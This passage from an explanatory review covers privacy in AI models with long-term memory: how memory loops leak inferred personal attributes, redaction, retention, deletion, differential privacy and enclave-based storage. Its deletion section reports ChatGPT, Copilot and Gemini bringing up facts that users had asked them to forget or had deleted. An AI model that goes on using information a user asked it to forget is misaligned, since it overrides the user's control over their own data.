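The researchers define leakage as the share of correct inferences, with less weight given to attributes that largely duplicate one another, such as personal and household income. After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% when the assistant used its memory and 53.3% when it didn't. The gap was between 5 and 8 percentage points for every model. Several attributes have only two possible values, so some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, and the gap is more informative than the totals. Still, keeping summaries of ordinary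 conversations was enough to produce most of the leakage, even when the assistant never looked at its memory.

The extra leakage came from a loop. In one simulation, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later session, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user does shift work. The user goes along with this and adds a new detail, which the next summary also records.

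Several measurements support this explanation. With memory in use, 38.1% of the assistant's responses mentioned user information that came only from an earlier session. Users' disclosures were similar with and without memory in the first session, when memory was still empty, and in opening messages. The difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. From then on, users disclosed the exact value of an attribute in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without.

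Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the loop reinforces itself. They continued the conversations for ten more sessions while another model removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. First disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as would be expected if each mention affected only the user's next message. One mention therefore makes later mentions more likely.

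Users can't easily break this loop. When the assistant repeated something false, they corrected it only 31% of the time, and a correction reveals the truth. If they didn't correct it, the false value often went into the next summary.

Refusing to answer can also reveal information about a user. In a version of the experiment that blocked users from stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had it. A refusal therefore triples the odds that a user is uninsured, so an observer who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to 25%.

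The assistant's model made the same kind of inference. For uninsured users, its next inference about insurance was correct 41% of the time after a refusal and 27% otherwise. For insured users, accuracy fell from 90% to 71% after a refusal, so refusing exposed some people and led the model to mislabel others. A language model decided when these users refused, and real people may behave differently. Refusing reveals nothing about someone who declines every personal question, whatever the answer would be.

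The researchers also ran a small pilot with eight people, who each held 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. The assistant could read its memory in alternating blocks of five sessions. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. By the end, the model was right about three to six of the eight for each person. It inferred 38 attributes correctly at some point, 31 of them for the first time in sessions with memory on, and the pattern held for every participant. For seven of the eight people, the model had worked out at least one fact that they didn't recall stating. The pilot is too small to show how large the effect is, but it makes it less likely that the loop occurs only with simulated users.

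### Three ways to weaken the loop

Kaneko and colleagues tried three remedies separately. The first used anonymising software to rewrite the user's messages before the assistant saw them. The second left the conversation unchanged and rewrote each summary before storing it. The third was an instruction to the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant could still draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred.

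The table gives averages for the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they followed on from earlier sessions.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Responses that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant doesn't use memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Assistant uses memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
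| Rewriting user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Rewriting memories before storage | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Telling the assistant not to state or presuppose attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The researchers prefer the instruction because it keeps most of the benefit of memory. It also takes little effort to add, so designers have little reason not to use it. But it only reduces leakage to the level of an assistant that keeps a record without using it. It slows the growth of the record but does not protect what is already stored. An operator, government or thief who has the record can read it without going through the assistant. The protection also depends on the operator, which can delete the instruction at any time.

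Rewriting messages reduces what the stored summaries contain, and so what all three parties can learn from them. The improvement was modest, however, and the assistant became much worse at continuing from earlier sessions. Rewriting keeps the original messages from the operator only if the software runs on the user's own device.

### How much detail to keep

A designer can also keep a fact but make it less exact. The nurse with ulcerative colitis was identifiable because the description would be expected to fit only 0.1 people in the world by chance. If the memory gave a region of 8 million people instead of a town of 80,000, and a ten-year age range instead of an exact age, it would fit about 100 people. The assistant could still plan meals around night shifts, but it could no longer suggest a nearby pharmacy.

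This kind of coarsening mainly helps against someone who obtains a memory without the account details. The operator already knows whose account it is, and so does a government that obtains the account. Against either of them, storing what the assistant needs to do without the reason helps more. The note "Prefers low-fibre meals" is enough for choosing a recipe. A search for everyone with bowel disease might still pick up that note, but the list would include many healthy people.

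Placeholders can hide exact details from the operator without losing them. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step system for doing this.

1. A small language model on the user's device finds sensitive passages and labels each with a type and a level of sensitivity. The levels cover identifying details, such as names and addresses; potentially harmful information, such as medical and financial records; and passwords and other credentials. Ordinary preferences and habits go through unchanged.
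2. The device replaces each passage with a typed placeholder, such as EMAIL_1, and keeps a table matching placeholders to real values. The operator's servers receive, process and remember only the placeholders.
3. When a reply contains a placeholder, the device puts the real value back before showing it to the user.

Keeping the type in placeholders helped preserve accuracy. On Mem0, an open-source memory system, the assistant answered 68.6% of test questions correctly with no protection, 67.9% with typed placeholders, 63.9% with generic placeholders, and 26.8% with irreversible asterisks. Across three memory systems and two sets of tests, typed placeholders never lowered accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points.

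Detection was less complete. The best version scored 86.0% on the researchers' own benchmark and 94.5% on another, compared with 78.4% and 86.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score combines how much of the sensitive material a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. Anything the detector misses reaches the operator as plain text. The conversations in the main benchmark were synthetic. Chen and colleagues measured privacy by how well the detector worked and didn't test what an attacker could infer from the remaining text.

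That text can reveal a lot. Suppose the operator receives a message saying that the user starts night shifts again at HOSPITAL_1 after PROCEDURE_1 and needs low-fibre meals. The labels that make the memory useful also show that the user probably works at a hospital and has had a medical procedure, and the meals suggest what kind. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, also warns that placeholders appearing together can make it possible to infer personal attributes.

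*LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a small test of 20 texts whose context identified someone, for example as a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A model judged that 95% of the texts still identified their subject after redaction, the same share as before. This rose to 100% when another model also rephrased the redacted texts. The judging model could see notes on who the subject was, so its task was easier than an attacker's. The test still shows why better detection won't solve the problem, since the user was asking about the relationships that identified the subject.

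When the matching table is only on the device, a thief or a government that obtains the operator's data gets placeholders for whatever the detector caught, but someone who takes the unlocked phone gets everything. An operator that supplies the app could also switch off the redaction in an update. Some tasks won't work, such as booking a medical appointment, because the servers have only the placeholder CLINIC_1 and not the clinic's name. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that redacting early also leaves fewer readable copies to delete later, because the model provider and the application's logs receive the same placeholders.

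### How long to keep it

Suppose a user makes 20 sensitive remarks a month. If the operator keeps them for five years, the store will hold 1,200. If the operator deletes each one after 90 days, the store will hold about 60, or 95% fewer. With Gemini's default of 18 months, it would hold 360.

These figures apply to someone who obtains the store once, through a theft, a sale of the company or a single government demand. A time limit protects much less against anyone with continuing access. All 1,200 remarks still pass through the operator's systems over the five years, and an intruder who copied the store every 90 days would collect nearly all of them. A court can also order the operator to suspend deletion. A short history can still reveal personal details, since a model may need only a small part of it to infer a user's country or gender, as Zaman and Garimella found.

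Summaries can undo most of the gain from expiry. Suppose the assistant's summary preserves one sensitive remark in four. After five years, 1,140 of the 1,200 remarks have expired, but about 285 of those survive in the summary. Together with the 60 recent remarks, that makes 345, nearly six times as many as the 90-day limit alone would leave. This comparison probably understates the harm, because a good summary keeps lasting, important facts such as a diagnosis and drops minor ones such as a complaint about a headache.

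To prevent this, each line of a summary needs to expire with the oldest chat behind it, or the system can regularly rebuild the summary from only the chats still within the limit. The rebuild must not use the previous summary as a source, or old facts will carry over indefinitely.

Users would then lose some things they wanted to keep, such as an allergy they mentioned four months ago. The assistant could ask whether to save such facts permanently in a short list that the user can see. Expiry would also remove some outdated information, such as a note about a job search that ended last year.

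Deleting memories to save space is not a substitute for a time limit. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) simulated six ways of choosing what to drop when memory is full, including dropping the oldest, least recently used or random items. A hybrid method had the best overall score, but Lin and colleagues note that the methods did not differ significantly on privacy.

### Deleting every copy

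A request to forget something may only stop the assistant from mentioning it, as with ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option. In Reglos, a research system that Lin and colleagues describe, asking the model in conversation to forget a fact adds an instruction not to use it, but anyone who reads the store can still find the fact.

Even real deletion often misses copies.

| Copy | Why ordinary deletion can miss it | What would remove it |
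|---|---|---|
| Summaries and extracted facts | The software stored them as separate entries | Deleting or rebuilding everything the model wrote with the original in view |
| Search index | It may only mark an entry as deleted, and the numbers it uses to represent text can reveal much of the wording | Rebuilding the index, or destroying the key that encrypts it |
| Database remnants and backups | Old text stays on disk until something overwrites it, and backups preserve earlier versions | Destroying the encryption key |
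| Logs and chats saved for review | Other systems hold them, with their own time limits | Short limits, or redaction before logging |
| Connected apps and exports | Someone else controls them | Action by whoever holds the copy |
| Trained weights | Training has mixed the text into the model's parameters | Retraining without it |

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of deletion failing in current products. ChatGPT brought up a fact right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot referred to a fact the user had removed from its saved memories, because the chat still contained it. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's remaining replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

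Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leftover summaries under controlled conditions in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an assistant a made-up secret code, let the system write a summary, and then deleted the original message. When asked, the assistant still gave the code in about two-thirds of cases. A matching assistant that had never received the code never produced it, which rules out guessing. The audit by Jarin and colleagues could not rule that out. The summaries copied the messages word for word, so the two-thirds rate doesn't carry over to commercial products. Once the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, the assistant no longer produced the code.

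To do this, a system has to record which messages the model could see each time it wrote a memory. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) build this record into the encryption. In their system, Linera, each message has its own key, and a summary's key depends on the keys to everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the summary. To forget a message, Linera changes its master key so it can never again produce that message's key. Every summary or fact written with the message in view then becomes unreadable, including copies in backups, and the system doesn't have to find them.

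The researchers tested Linera on ten long conversations in which they had planted 71 secrets, such as door codes. They deleted the messages containing the secrets, then gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of the secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. With a separate key for each message but no link to the summaries, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the information into other memories.

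The drawback is that Linera also erases memories unrelated to the secret if the model saw the secret while writing them. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a random fraction *p* of all messages, its chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When the user deletes 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance.

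In the test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Designers who want precise deletion should therefore have the model write memories from short stretches of conversation. Rewriting the lost session summaries from the surviving messages restored answer quality, but required running the model again.

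Linera protects deleted text against a later theft or government demand, but not against an operator that copied the text earlier. A backup of the old master key would make everything readable again. If the user mentioned the door code in another message, they have to delete that message too.

Linera also doesn't remove anything from a model that has already trained on the chats. Researchers are developing machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Lin and colleagues caution that evidence that data was deleted from memory doesn't show that it was deleted from the model's weights. They also cite work showing that someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning may find it easier to tell whose data it trained on. An operator can avoid these problems by never training on users' chats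 and memories.

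## Limiting what answers reveal with differential privacy

Even a few stored facts are useful only if they change an assistant's answers, so anyone who sees those answers can learn something about the facts. If an assistant keeps sending a meal-planning app low-fibre recipes for one user, the company behind the app can guess that the user has a bowel disease without reading the memory.

Differential privacy can limit how much a series of answers reveals, but it fits an assistant much less well than a census, because a personal answer is supposed to depend on one person. Census tables combine data from many people, so they can be useful even though no single resident has much effect on them.

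### How accurate a protected answer can be

Suppose an assistant has *k* equally common kinds of user, each needing a different answer. Suppose also that the protection covers the whole profile with δ = 0, so replacing one kind of user with any other can make an answer at most e^ε times as likely.

One kind of user, such as nurses on night shifts, can serve as a reference. The assistant gives them each of the *k* answers with some probability, and those probabilities add up to 1. For users of any other kind, the probability of getting their right answer is at most e^ε times the probability that the nurses get that same answer. The probabilities of a right answer for all *k* kinds of user therefore add up to at most e^ε, so their average is at most e^ε/*k*.

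With 100 kinds of user and an ε of 1, the assistant can be right at most 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for blind guessing. To be right 90% of the time, it needs an ε of about 4.5 for every answer, because e^ε must be at least 90.

That figure is only a minimum. The most accurate method possible here is a multiple-choice version of randomised response, which gives the right answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + *k* − 1), according to *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016). With 100 kinds of user, it needs an ε of 6.8 to be right 90% of the time. An observer who thought all 100 kinds equally likely can then be 90% sure, after seeing one answer, which kind of user received it. In this example, the answers can't become more useful to the user without becoming equally informative to the observer.

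Researchers met the same obstacle in recommendation systems long before assistants had memory. In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) studied systems that base recommendations on the links in a social network. They concluded that good private recommendations were feasible only for a small share of users or with a lenient ε. For a method that counts shared friends, this was true even when the system had to hide only the links between other people.

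An assistant can be more accurate if it chooses between fewer answers. With only two, an ε of 1 allows 73% accuracy. It can also gain accuracy by protecting less of the profile. Lin and colleagues measured this effect with small models that each learned one user's preferences from made-up data. At an ε of 16, average accuracy was 79.1% when the guarantee covered a change to any one recorded preference and 57.2% when it covered changes to any 16, compared with 50% for guessing.

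### What repeated answers add up to

Suppose an app repeatedly queries an assistant about whether a user has diabetes, and the assistant randomises each answer independently at an ε of 1. Each answer is true 73% of the time, so a single answer is weak evidence, but the app can take the majority of many. After 11 answers, the majority is right about 95% of the time, and after 100 it is wrong less than once in a million. An app that queries the assistant once a day to plan dinner would collect 100 answers in just over three months.

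The assistant could instead draw one random answer, save it and reuse it, so the app would learn nothing more by asking again. However, the saved answer would be wrong for 27% of users, and some people with diabetes would never get suitable recipes.

Reuse also fails when the fact changes, as it does with pregnancy. If the assistant keeps the old answer, advice based on it will be out of date. If it draws a new answer whenever the fact changes, the answer has a 61% chance of flipping, and a flip would reveal the change to the app because a saved answer never flips otherwise. Drawing on a fixed schedule avoids this signal but uses more of the privacy budget. Drawing every three months at an ε of 1 adds 4 to the total each year.

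A designer can cap the total privacy loss, but the cap has to be low to give much protection. A total of 5 can multiply an observer's odds by 148, so someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the user had diabetes could end up about 60% sure. Once the total reaches the cap, no further answer to that observer can depend on the fact. Lin and colleagues point out that renewed consent from the user does not reset past privacy loss.

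### Choosing from a fixed list of answer modes

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works within such a cap. The assistant protects one attribute at a time and chooses from a short list of ways to answer.

1. The designer lists the attributes to protect, such as diabetes and debt, and groups together all the memories that could suggest each one. A memory can belong to more than one group.
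2. Each topic, such as food or money, has a fixed list of answer modes. One mode might favour meals that are suitable for controlling blood sugar, and one is always generic. The list is public and the same for every user.
3. When an app sends a request, a trusted program reads the memories assigned to that topic and scores how well each mode fits them. It then picks a mode at random, giving better-fitting modes a higher chance.
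4. The program keeps a ledger for each protected attribute. It charges the ε of the selection to every attribute whose group includes a memory it read. If this would take any of those ledgers over its cap, the program uses the generic mode instead and charges nothing.
5. A language model writes the answer from the request, the chosen mode and the earlier exchange with the app. It never receives the memories.

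The cap holds for the whole exchange even if the app bases its questions on earlier answers. With a cap of 2, the exchange can multiply an observer's odds by at most 7.4, which would raise a 1% suspicion to about 7%.

The main tests used this cap. In one version of the system, each selection used up a third of the cap, so the program could make three selections that drew on a protected attribute before it had to use the generic mode. Even those three depended only weakly on memory. Under the researchers' scoring formula, a mode that the memories fully supported was about 1.4 times as likely to be selected as an equally relevant mode with no support from memory. A second version spread the cap over a set of requests whose number was known in advance.

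Kim and colleagues tested both versions on 320 pairs of made-up memory stores. One store in each pair contained evidence of type-2 diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt or recent job loss, and the other was the same except for the four to six memories that could suggest the condition. The researchers put the same 16 requests to both stores and trained a classifier to tell the resulting conversations apart. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a conversation from a store with the condition above one from a store without it. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

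Across three small open-weight models, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.94 when the model received the raw memories, and between 0.46 and 0.54 with DP-MemView. The table gives the results for one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Suitable personalisation means advice that a user with the condition should get, and misplaced personalisation means the same kind of advice given to a user without it.

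| How the assistant used memory | Classifier's AUC | Suitable personalisation | Misplaced personalisation | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Raw memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Raw memories, with explicit mentions deleted from the answers | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| DP-MemView, three selections | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DP-MemView, cap spread over planned requests | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
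| Random modes with no cap | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Best-fitting mode instead of a random one, three selections | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Deleting explicit mentions of the condition barely helped, because the advice still revealed it. DP-MemView did much better against the classifier, and its personalisation scores were similar to those for raw memories. But choosing modes at random made its advice worse, as the last row shows. A version that picked the best-fitting mode for its three selections, and then used the generic mode as before, gave more suitable advice and much less misplaced advice, such as diabetic recipes for people who don't have diabetes.

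These results also suggest stronger privacy than the method guarantees. A total ε of 2 allows an AUC of up to about 0.88, which is higher than this classifier achieved with Qwen's raw memories. The low AUCs therefore depend partly on the attack the researchers chose, and a better attack might reveal more. The comparison of answer quality may also not hold for larger models, which could make better use of raw memories than models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

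### What DP-MemView assumes

The proof holds only if the designer has put every memory that could suggest an attribute into that attribute's group. For the nurse with ulcerative colitis, the group would have to include the low-fibre meals, the regular hospital appointments and the preference for a seat near the toilet. If the designer left out the seat preference, the guarantee wouldn't cover what it revealed. Nobody has a reliable way to build these groups from thousands of loosely worded memories.

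The program must also choose which memories to read without looking at their contents. It can use the request, the topic and a fixed layout, but it can't search for the memories that match best. This rules out the kind of chat search that Claude uses, unless the search is also differentially private and the program records its privacy loss in the ledgers.

The app must not receive anything else that depends on the raw memories. When Kim and colleagues exposed the program's highest internal score, a classifier using that score reached an AUC of 0.976, even though the answers were as well protected as before.

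An assistant's actions can also break the differential privacy guarantee, as Lin and colleagues show with an assistant that books appointments. Suppose it checks the raw memory and requests evening slots only for users who can attend in the evening, and always for those users. A single evening request then proves that the user can attend in the evening, and no finite ε allows that certainty. To keep the guarantee, the assistant would have to stop requesting evening slots even for users who can attend them.

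Finally, the cap covers only one interaction, with a ledger that starts at zero. If an app could begin a new interaction every week, each with a cap of 2, the caps would add up to more than 100 within a year. For an assistant with persistent memory, the ledger has to last as long as the app can keep its records, and apps owned by the same company would need to share one. But with a lasting cap of 2, which allows three selections, the assistant would stop tailoring meals to the user's diabetes after the third dinner.

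### Releasing withheld facts as random categories

An assistant can also let users decide which facts need protection. In *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the user marks each fact in a profile as shared or withheld, and software on the user's side prepares a version of the profile to send with a request. The software copies the shared facts unchanged and replaces each withheld fact with a category drawn at random from a fixed public list, such as eight age bands or twelve kinds of work. Categories closer to the true fact are more likely to be drawn. If a withheld fact has no such list, the software leaves it out.

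In one example, a French-speaking cultural project manager wants help describing their skills. They share their language and occupation but withhold their internships and master's degree. The simpler version of the system replaces the internships with "plant and machine operators" and the degree with a post-secondary qualification below university level. Both replacements are false, but the shared occupation still points to the kind of work the user withheld.

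The fuller version, DP-BLOCK, deals with this by also generalising shared facts that would give away withheld ones. A small model uses the field names to decide which facts to generalise, without seeing the withheld values. In the example, DP-BLOCK replaced the occupation with "Managers".

Li and colleagues tested this on 500 profiles based on real chatbot requests, though the users' sharing choices were synthetic. DP-BLOCK kept 89% of the shared facts. At every budget, the released profile revealed at most 35% of the withheld facts, word for word or in paraphrase. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they revealed as few withheld facts as DP-BLOCK did.

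The tests covered 13 total budgets, doubling from 2 to 8,192, and the mathematical guarantee is meaningful only at the lowest of them. An observer's 1% suspicion about the withheld facts could rise to at most 7% at a budget of 2, 36% at 4, and 97% at 8. At 8,192, the odds could grow by a factor with 3,558 digits. The limit for a single fact is tighter, because the software divides the budget equally between the protected facts. With four facts, a total of 16 gives each an ε of 4. But even with 20 facts, a total of 8,192 gives each about 410.

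Disclosure stayed at or below 35% at the highest budgets because the categories are broad. The software nearly always chooses the closest category there, so the result is ordinary coarsening with hardly any randomness. At the lowest budgets, such as a total budget of 2 shared by four facts, the software is at most 1.3 times as likely to choose the closest category as the least suitable one, so the app receives a nearly random occupation.

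Sending random categories may not be better than sending nothing. At a privacy budget of 64, DP-BLOCK revealed 15% of withheld facts in profiles laid out as lists. A simple filter that deleted the withheld facts and stripped identifiers from the rest revealed 7%, and a model acting as judge rated its answers slightly higher. The filter kept 74% of the shared facts, compared with 89% for DP-BLOCK, but a designer could avoid much of that loss by deleting only the withheld facts.

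The same judge preferred answers written without a profile to those written with the full one. It saw only the task and the answers, so it couldn't assess how well they fit the user's circumstances, and the test can't show whether the random categories helped. Until a better test shows that they do, a designer should leave withheld facts out by default and send a category only when a task needs one.

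As with a saved answer, reusing a saved release adds nothing to the total privacy loss. But DP-BLOCK can't always reuse one, because its choice of which facts to generalise may depend on the request. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the shared facts or the request itself. In the tests, a simulated attacker with both could still recover many withheld facts, even when the released profile revealed few of them directly.

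### Which parties learn less

DP-MemView and Profile-DP are most useful against connected apps. An app that sees only the assistant's answers, or only a released profile, can learn only a limited amount about the protected facts if the privacy budget is small and the assumptions hold.

Differentially private methods can also limit what the company that runs the language model learns from memory, but only if the profile and the program that reads it stay on the user's device. The company would then receive an answer mode or a released profile, but it would still receive the user's requests. Someone who types a question about their surgery discloses the surgery to the company, regardless of how the program handles stored memories.

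If the operator keeps the raw memories on its own servers, neither system protects them from the operator, a government or a thief, just as the noise in published census statistics doesn't protect the confidential census file. Someone with access to the operator's store could search it for everyone with diabetes without sending a request through DP-MemView, so the ledgers would stay at zero.

### Statistics about many users

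Differential privacy works much better when an operator wants to know how people in general use its assistant, such as how many users correct a memory or which topics they delete most often. These questions cover many people, so the answers hardly need to depend on any one of them.

Google already applies differential privacy to some Gemini conversations. *Urania*, by Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), describes a system that groups similar conversations and extracts keywords from each group, using differentially private methods for both steps. A language model then turns the results into a summary. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model detecting and removing private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes Urania as similar to Anthropic's Clio but with formal privacy guarantees.

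*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. The researchers sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups and reported how common 21 features were in them, such as changing the background or asking for a particular artistic style, without looking at any individual prompts or images. All the published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04, so including one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely.

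That is a far stronger guarantee than any personalised system in this section offers, and the large number of conversations makes it practical. If an operator used an ε of 0.04 for a single count with Laplace noise, the typical error would be about 35. That would be negligible in a count of 2.1 million, but 70% of the total in a group of 50 conversations, the smallest size that Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept. They also found that noise made precise comparisons of the prompts' language impossible.

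Like the noise in the census tables, the guarantee doesn't hide facts about groups. It also protects each conversation rather than each user, so it weakens as a person has more conversations in the data. For someone with 50 conversations, ε rises to 2, and for someone with 200 it rises to 8, which would allow a 1% suspicion to become 97%. Heavy users, who have the most detailed profiles, therefore get the weakest guarantee. An operator can correct this by limiting how many conversations it counts from each person. With a maximum of five, the same settings would give every user an ε of at most 0.2.

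## Keeping the operator from reading the memory

An operator that can read its users' memories can search them for everyone with diabetes, even if its assistant reveals little to connected apps. To prevent this, a designer has to keep both the readable text and the decryption keys away from the operator. The memory can stay on the user's device, or the operator can store it encrypted while the user holds the key. A third option is to let the operator's servers decrypt it only inside a trusted enclave, and a fourth is to have them compute on it while it stays encrypted.

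| Arrangement | Where readable text exists | Who holds the keys | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and model on the device | On the device | The user's device | Large models, storage space, easy syncing, and the memory itself if the user loses the device without a backup |
| Encrypted storage with user-held keys | On the device, and wherever the model runs | The user | Search on the server, and the operator's help in recovering a lost key |
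| Trusted enclave | On the device and, during a request, in the enclave | The user's device, which lends the key to the enclave | Some speed, extra cost, and easy debugging |
| Computation on encrypted data | On the device | The user | So much speed that large models become impractical |

### Where the readable text ends up

Suppose the nurse with ulcerative colitis asks the assistant for a quick dinner idea before a night shift. If the memory and the model are both on the phone, the phone finds the note about low-fibre meals and writes the answer. The operator receives nothing, and a government that wanted a list of people with bowel disease would have to break into phones one at a time. But a phone can run only a fairly small model. In *Opal*, a paper on private memory for assistants, Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) add that a personal archive can outgrow a single device, may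 be lost with the device, and is hard to share between devices.

Many designs store the memory on the user's phone but run the model on the operator's servers. The phone picks out the relevant notes and uploads them with the question. Unless something else protects the request, the operator can read both the notes and the question, and it could rebuild much of the profile by logging a year of requests. It still can't search notes that the phone has never uploaded.

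Keeping everything on the phone also makes the phone a better target. In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for AI on Android phones. It is meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the operating system, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026).

Encrypted storage with a user-held key solves the problems of space and syncing. The operator keeps a file that it can't read, and any device with the key can open it. But the server can't search the file, so a device has to download it, find the relevant notes and send them to the model in readable form. A user who loses the key also loses the memory, unless the operator keeps a spare key, which would let it read everything. Users can avoid both problems by setting up a second device or printing a recovery code before they lose the key.

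The encryption also has to last as long as the profile is sensitive, because a thief can copy the encrypted file now and wait for a way to decrypt it. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, answered "I don't know" when asked whether AI's recent mathematical results could break cryptography (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*).

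An enclave lets the user keep the key and still use a large model on a server. The device sends the key through an encrypted channel to the enclave, which decrypts the memory, answers the question, encrypts anything new and erases the readable copy. Outside the user's device, text is readable only inside the enclave, and only while the enclave handles the request.

Computing on encrypted data would avoid even that. Suppose a user wants a server to add 23 and 19 without learning either number. The user adds a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second. The server adds 1,023 and 2,019 to get 3,042, and the user subtracts 3,000 to get 42. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to multiplication and so, in principle, to any calculation. A language model needs billions of such steps for each word, and each step takes far more computation on encrypted numbers than on ordinary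 ones. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on enclaves for language models, concludes that this extra computation has so far kept cryptographic methods impractical at that scale. For now, an operator that wants to offer a large model while keeping users' data private from itself has to use enclaves.

### How a device checks an enclave

A user can't inspect the operator's data centre, so the user's device relies on attestation for evidence that it is talking to a real enclave running the promised software. Products differ in the details, but a sound version works as follows.

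1. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the enclave's software in a public log that it can add to but can't edit. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When a server starts the software, the processor computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The user's device connects and sends a new random number.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the random number and the enclave's public encryption key. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the signature came from a genuine chip and which security updates the chip has.
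5. The device checks the signature, the random number and the updates, and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. If they all pass, the device encrypts the question and the memory key so that only that enclave can open them.

Each check can fail if the engineers make a mistake. Before Meta launched Private Processing, which uses enclaves to run AI features on encrypted WhatsApp messages, the security firm Trail of Bits examined it and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used them to run code that copied every message while attestation still succeeded. It also relied on the chip's firmware to report its own update level, so an old version with known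 security holes could have passed as new.

Another mistake in the original design was leaving out the random number. Without it, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its signed statement and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere and presented them to users indefinitely. Meta fixed these problems before launch. Of the 28 issues, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones.

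Attestation also proves only which code is running, and that code may have a flaw. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November attack on NEAR AI, a company that sells access to models in enclaves. The software serving the models had a control route that could run any code sent to it, and NEAR AI had never set a password for it. An attacker reached the route through a second flaw and ran malicious code. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of the software since July and noticed the missing password in August, but it missed the two flaws that made the attack possible. Phala, another provider that relies on enclaves, had a server breached that staff had left in a bypass mode meant for developers.

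Public code therefore helps only if competent people read it. Miller found only one professional audit, done in 2025, of the software underlying these two providers' systems. Large companies can pay for more scrutiny, as Meta did, and the Trail of Bits audit shows how much they may need it.

### What the disk gives away

Enclave memory is scarce and expensive, so an assistant with years of memories has to store most of them encrypted on ordinary disks. This creates a further problem, because the operator runs those disks and can log every read.

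Suppose the operator sees a new record, number 8,112, appear on the disk just after an email arrives from a hospital. Months later the user asks a question, and the enclave reads record 8,112 and two others that appeared the same week. The operator can't read the question or the records, but it can guess the question was about the hospital. Kaviani and colleagues consider these access patterns nearly as revealing as the question itself, because an assistant retrieves memories that resemble the question.

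The enclave could hide which entries it uses by loading the user's entire store for every question. For a store of 524,000 entries, it would have to read 4.55 GiB each time.

Opal, which Kaviani and colleagues released in April 2026, instead uses oblivious RAM, a way of accessing storage that hides which record is being read. It arranges encrypted blocks in a tree and assigns each record to a random path from the top to the bottom. To read a record, the enclave fetches blocks from every level of its path, including dummies and unrelated records, and then assigns the record to a new random path. If the user asks about the surgery twice, the operator sees two unrelated random paths. Doubling the number of records adds only about one level to the tree, so the work per read grows slowly.

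The number of reads could still reveal something about the question. If a question about a birthday needed three records and one about a long illness needed 40, the operator could tell them apart by counting. Many memory systems search in several rounds, using each result to decide where to look next, so the count varies with the question. Opal avoids this by making all such decisions inside the enclave before it accesses the disk. Here is how it handles a question such as "What did the clinic write last week about lifting?"

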